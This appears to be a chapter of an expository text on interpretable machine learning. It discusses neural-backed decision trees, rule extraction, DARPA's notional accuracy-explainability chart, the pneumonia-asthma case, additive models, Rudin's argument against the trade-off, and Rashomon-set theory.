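Rules about single pixels are rarely useful, so hybrid models use a deep network to process the image first. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the last layer of an image network with a decision tree. The ordinary last layer has a list of weights for each class. The method pairs classes with similar weights, then combines the pairs into larger groups until they form a tree. Each branch gets the average weights of the classes below it. As in Frosst and Hinton's soft decision trees, the model multiplies the probabilities along each path and predicts the most likely class.

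Suppose the first decision gives "animal" 55% and "vehicle" 45%. If the animal branch is evenly split between cat and dog, each gets 27.5%. If the vehicle branch gives "car" 95%, "car" gets about 43% overall and wins, although "animal" scored higher at the first decision. This allows the tree to recover from early mistakes, but the path to "car" does not fully explain the answer, because the reader also needs to know why the other paths scored lower.

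The network needs further training to suit the tree. Without it, the ResNet18 tree was 14 percentage points less accurate than the original network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and nearly 19 points less accurate on Tiny ImageNet. With it, the tree did about as well as the original:

| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Tree accuracy | Ordinary last layer after the same training |
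|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 76.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.87% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | 66.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | 68.51% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | not reported |

The last column is a fairer baseline, because the further training also improved the network when it kept its ordinary last layer. The tree does no worse than this baseline on CIFAR-100, but scores 2.3 points lower on Tiny ImageNet with ResNet18.

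The tree has only one path per class, but each decision depends on a weighted sum of all the activations that reach the last layer. NeSyFOLD uses simpler conditions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, it turns each filter into an on-off symbol, then learns rules with exceptions from these symbols. To keep the rules short, developers can first train the network to rely on a few elite filters, much as in Elite BackProp.

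In *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, Parise and Mac Namee (2025) learned rules from a network that compares parts of an image with learned example patches, called prototypes. One rule identifies a black-billed cuckoo if prototypes 77 and 78 are present and prototype 22 is absent. For ten kinds of birds, they obtained 71 rules with an average of 2.42 conditions each. The rules were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the network, and the two agreed on 70.4% of images.

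These figures are rough because the test set had only about 84 images. The rules came from about 196 other images, fewer than three per rule, so some rules may describe individual photographs more than species. The baseline was the prototype network rather than an ordinary one, so the comparison also leaves out any accuracy lost by using prototypes.

### What stays opaque

Like Odense's rules for the last layer, the rules in these hybrids do not explain how the network recognises its symbols. Extending them to earlier layers is difficult. *ERIC* (2020) extracted rules about the filters of a convolutional network and found that adding more layers lowered accuracy and made the rule set grow exponentially.

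People also have to work out what the symbols mean. This is easiest when there are few of them and the right meanings are known. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trains a model to learn the rules of a game of noughts and crosses in which handwritten digits stand for the marks. After training, the paper checks whether each of three output units responds consistently to the digits for a nought, a cross or an empty square, and names the unit accordingly.

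Symbols that a network learns on its own may have no existing name. In *ERIC*, rule extraction reduced the filters to inspect from 512 to 33 in the best case. Some of these filters split the dataset's three classes into narrower types of scene that the dataset did not label, and it was unclear how several forest filters differed. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) trains the part of the model that finds symbols together with the part that learns rules, so nobody has to label the symbols in advance, but someone still has to interpret them afterwards.

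Wan and colleagues name the branches of their trees automatically using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. A branch that leads to cats and dogs is named "mammal". But the network may group fish with boats because both appear in water, and WordNet has no category for things found in water. The names are still partly justified. A tree's "animal or vehicle" decision was right 75% of the time on images of animals and vehicles from classes it had not learned, compared with 66% for the original network's answers.

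Readable names did not help people much in finding mistakes. In one survey, people had to pick which of three images the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses when they saw the tree's decisions without the last step, and in 87 when they saw heat maps and class probabilities. Guessing would give about 200. People would probably have done better with the tree if they had seen the last step, where about 37% of its errors occur.

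The decisions were better at persuading people. In another survey, people classified very blurred images with the help of two conflicting predictions, one from the tree and one from the original network. Each model was right in 30% of cases, but people agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%. Wan and colleagues describe this as an improvement in trust, but the extra trust was unwarranted, because the tree was right no more often than the network.

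## Whether transparent models are less accurate

Some rule learners, such as RRL, predict about as well as opaque models, and others do much worse. Many researchers believe that the most accurate models are generally the hardest to understand, and that choosing a transparent model therefore means accepting more errors. This belief is a common reason for keeping a neural network and explaining it afterwards.

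### DARPA's chart

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, built a four-year programme on the view that transparent models are less accurate. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The next day the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed applicants a chart of the trade-off in slides also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The chart plots model types such as deep learning and decision trees by accuracy and explainability.

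The chart was not based on data. Its axes have no numbers, and Gunning labelled it "notional". Gunning and Aha used the same word for a later version in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), as did Turek in *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), after taking over as manager. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) includes a similar chart, which it calls "tentative", and warns that complex models are not necessarily more accurate.

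Rudin doubts that real data would produce such a smooth curve. She asks which algorithms it would compare, since comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair. She also objects that the chart seems to assume a fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally improve their data after interpreting the first results.

DARPA hoped to reduce the trade-off in three ways. The first was to infer a readable model from an opaque one, as rule extraction does. The second was to train models that are readable from the start, such as rule lists. The third was to modify deep networks so that they learn features people can recognise.

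The programme ended in 2021 without replacing the chart with measurements. DARPA had planned to test its teams' systems on common problems but decided that a wider variety of tasks would be more valuable, so the results do not compare the model types on equal terms. The people who ran the programme reported some evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a system to give explanations as well as answers may help it learn better by providing extra guidance. They added that this may not always hold, and that much work remained to establish when it does.

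### The pneumonia networks that stayed on the shelf

The best-known real example is the pneumonia project in which asthma appeared to protect patients. Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find people with pneumonia whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods, including a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression. They had records for 14,199 hospital patients and used 4,352 of these for testing. Each record contained 46 facts about the patient, such as age, temperature and whether they had asthma.

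For each model, the researchers selected the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival and counted how many had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of the selected group had died, for every model. When they selected between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of one another. A difference of one percentage point still matters when the error rate is so low, because it would mean 13 deaths in a group of 1,306 patients, which is 30% of the test set.

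*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) ranks the neural networks first by AUC. On these data, the networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.843. On another pneumonia dataset the gap was wider, with 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression. These results are compatible with those of Cooper and colleagues, because AUC depends on how a model ranks all the patients, and Cooper and colleagues looked at the patients it rated safest.

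The rule learner was less accurate than the networks, but people could read it. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe how it worked. One program generated many rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program then chose a subset that minimised the total cost of errors on the training data. The researchers could set how much worse it was to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk":

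| Relative cost of missing a death | Patients rated low-risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 (98.9%) | 422 (9.8%) | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 (67.2%) | 88 (3.0%) | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 (34.9%) | 15 (1.0%) | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 (6.6%) | 1 (0.3%) | 16.9% |

The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients rated low-risk, so the most useful rules in this table were right less than half the time. The most accurate rules would have been dangerous because they rated nearly everyone low-risk. A model that predicted survival for every patient would have been 89.6% accurate. Plotting these rule sets by accuracy would have ranked them in the wrong order for the hospital.

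The rule learner revealed the asthma pattern in one of the pneumonia datasets. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and without that treatment their risk would have been much higher.

Ambrosino and colleagues had already pointed out that all the patients in the data had been in hospital, so the rules could safely select people for treatment at home only if those people would do equally well there. That assumption was wrong for patients with asthma.

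The asthma rule was easy to delete. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers could also have repaired the networks, for instance by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending these women home. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing a single weight.

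Because the rules contained the pattern, the researchers inferred that the networks had learned it too. This was a sensible precaution, and it shows that rules can be useful even if they do not faithfully represent a network. The rules had revealed a fault in the data that could affect any model trained on it.

The team later returned to neural networks. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper and colleagues, 2005), they trained 11 models on data from 1,601 patients to predict death within 30 days, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. A special version of a neural network did best on 686 further patients. Counting intensive care as a bad outcome may have weakened the asthma pattern, because some patients saved by intensive care would no longer have counted as low-risk.

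### What the additive model achieved

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. Such a model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here b is a constant, and the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A term such as f₁₂ covers two inputs together, and people can view it as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 terms for single inputs and 10 for pairs.

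For example, if the baseline is −2.2, the risk starts at 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, so an otherwise average patient of that age has a total of −1.85, a risk of 13.6%. For an otherwise average patient under 50, the age term is about −0.27, which lowers the risk to 7.8%.

Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

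| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many decision trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison leaves out neural networks, but if the earlier networks' advantage of about 0.02 over logistic regression held here, they would score roughly 0.86, level with the additive model. Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression seems to come from how it used the measurements. Doctors had divided age and other values into ranges for the logistic regression. When the additive model used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

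The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and users could correct this by redrawing or deleting one graph. Two other graphs suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were protective, probably for similar reasons. No one on the original project had noticed either pattern. The heart rate graph had a strange gap, which led the researchers to discover that the database recorded no values between 40 and 120 because whoever compiled it had entered normal heart rates as zero.

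Correcting the asthma graph could lower the model's measured accuracy. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive treatment as those in the training data, so a model that rates them as high-risk will look wrong about many who survived. A model therefore gets a higher AUC for rating them as low-risk, a mistake that could kill someone if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home. In such cases, a drop in test accuracy may not be a real drawback of transparency.

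These results support additive models rather than rules. A rule list often decides a case with one or two conditions, whereas the pneumonia model always adds up 56 terms. The additive model is transparent in Lipton's looser sense, because each term has its own meaning. Even that description fits the readmission model less well, because it has 4,456 terms. For that model, Caruana and colleagues showed only the terms that contributed most to an individual patient's risk.

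### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful measurements, and it has four steps:

1. On well-prepared data of this kind, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well.
2. There are therefore many different models with nearly the same accuracy.
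3. A large collection of accurate models probably includes a simple one.
4. With enough computation and expertise, people can find it.

Her evidence for the first step comes largely from her own projects. In one, she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved performance far more, and the most accurate models were simple ones with carefully constructed inputs. Transparency can therefore raise accuracy, although an analyst who had improved the data this way could then train a complex model on them.

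Rudin's best-known example is little evidence that short rules can match a complicated model learned from data. CORELS' three rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. But Rudin explains that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison is still a good argument against secrecy.

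The longer model in this example is also more prone to typing errors, because someone has to enter all its factors by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one, compared with 3% for a form with three. Tests on clean data don't measure this advantage of a short model.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more work, because experts have to decide what counts as interpretable in their field and finding the best short model is a hard computational problem. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when decisions seriously affect people's lives, and proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

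*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which whoever deploys a black box must first prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This would be very hard to prove, because even CORELS' guarantee covers only short rule lists, and nobody can search every kind of model a person might understand. The weaker proposal would be much easier to enforce, and it would produce the measurements DARPA's chart lacks.

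### When a simple, accurate model should exist

The second and third steps of Rudin's argument have a mathematical form. Semenova and colleagues (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, study the "Rashomon set", the models whose error is close to the lowest possible:

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

where θ is the extra error that users are willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the volume of this set divided by the volume of all the models under consideration. Semenova and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the set contains simpler models, so people can know that one exists before they look for it.

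The assumptions matter because whether the set of accurate models contains a simple one depends on the set's shape as well as its size. Suppose a model has two weights between 0 and 1 and counts as simple if both are multiples of 0.1. If the accurate models fill a square with sides of 0.15, the ratio is only 0.0225, but the square must contain a simple model because any interval of that length includes a multiple of 0.1. If they instead fill a strip in which the first weight lies between 0.42 and 0.47 and the second can vary by 0.9, the ratio is twice as large, but the strip contains no simple model because there is no multiple of 0.1 between 0.42 and 0.47.

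*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that simple models should do well when the data are noisy, meaning that outcomes are partly random or wrongly recorded. Suppose a complicated model would be right 98% of the time and a simple one 94% if every label were correct. If 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, their measured accuracies fall to 78.8% and 76.4%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. The complicated model is also more likely to learn accidental patterns from the wrong labels. Whether someone will be rearrested or die of pneumonia depends on many things that no database records, so similar results from simple and complicated models are unsurprising in these fields.

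The paper also reports Rashomon ratios for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets. The ratio fell as the models became more complex, so a larger share of the simple models came close to the best in their class. This does not show that the best simple model is as accurate as the best complex one. Many small trees could be nearly as accurate as the best small tree, and all of them could still be less accurate than a neural network.

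Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain when a restriction to interpretable models costs accuracy. They do not try to define interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some of the available models as acceptable and that training must choose among those. In standard learning theory, the resulting error has two parts:

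error of the trained model = lowest error available + extra error from having limited data

A trained model's error is the error of the best model the training program could have chosen, plus any extra error from choosing a worse one. Requiring the model to be transparent removes some of the choices. This can never reduce the first part of the error, but it can reduce the second, because a program that chooses from fewer models is less likely to pick one that fits the training data only by chance.

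Suppose the best neural network of some design would have an error of 8% and the best short rule list 10%. Training on only a few hundred examples might add 5 points to the network's error and 1 point to the rule list's, making the rule list more accurate, with an error of 11% against 13%. With a million examples, both additions might almost vanish, and restricting the model to a short rule list would raise the error by about 2 points. If the acceptable models include one as accurate as the best network, there need not be a gap even with unlimited data.

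Rudin is right that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not necessary, but whether one exists depends on the task, the amount of data and what people accept as interpretable. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Researchers then have to measure, for each task, how much accuracy they lose by using the best interpretable model.

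### Comparisons across tables of data

Bell and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and explainability in two areas of public policy. They tested how well people understood the models, for example by asking them to anticipate a model's output, rather than assuming that some types of model are easier to understand. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But they also found that people could understand black-box models accompanied by explanations as well as they could understand supposedly interpretable models, which fits poorly with both DARPA's chart and Rudin's position.

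The evidence for additive models is broader. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. This agrees with Caruana and colleagues' results on hospital data.

Whether rule-based models are less accurate depends more on their length. RRL's more accurate models contained many rules, and CORELS' short lists scored lower on the income data. The claim that "interpretable models" match opaque ones on tabular data may therefore hold for a model made of 56 graphs or a large set of weighted rules, but not for a short list of rules.

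Opaque models for tables are also improving. TabPFN is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables before it sees the user's data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that it outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. Many of the older results in which transparent models tied with opaque ones involved random forests or boosted trees, so they do not show that a transparent model would match TabPFN. Restricting the choice to simple models should help most on small tables, where limited data cause more of the error, but TabPFN can also reduce that error by drawing on what it learned from other tables.

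### Images and language

Rules about raw images or text have no comparable record of matching a network's accuracy. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike a condition in a medical table such as "plasma glucose above 176", which means the same thing in every row. Boutay and colleagues' thousands of rules for small colour photographs were far less accurate than their network. Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree was also much less accurate than its network, even on handwritten digits, which are easier to classify.

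Noise also limits accuracy less in image recognition than in predicting rearrest, because people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat. A better model can therefore outperform others by a wider margin. Large collections of images and text reduce the extra error from limited data, which removes one of the advantages of simple models.

Language poses the same difficulty as images, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. J-Miner's scorecards matched the language model much better when they used events inside the model instead of words from the text, so the better rules relied on the network to interpret the text first.

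Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She argues that developers can still build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. Her definition allows for this because it ranges from models that people can understand completely to ones with only light constraints on their form. Wan and colleagues' decision tree, an example of such a compromise, was nearly as accurate as the original network on ImageNet, but the part of the network that turned pixels into the tree's inputs was as opaque as before.
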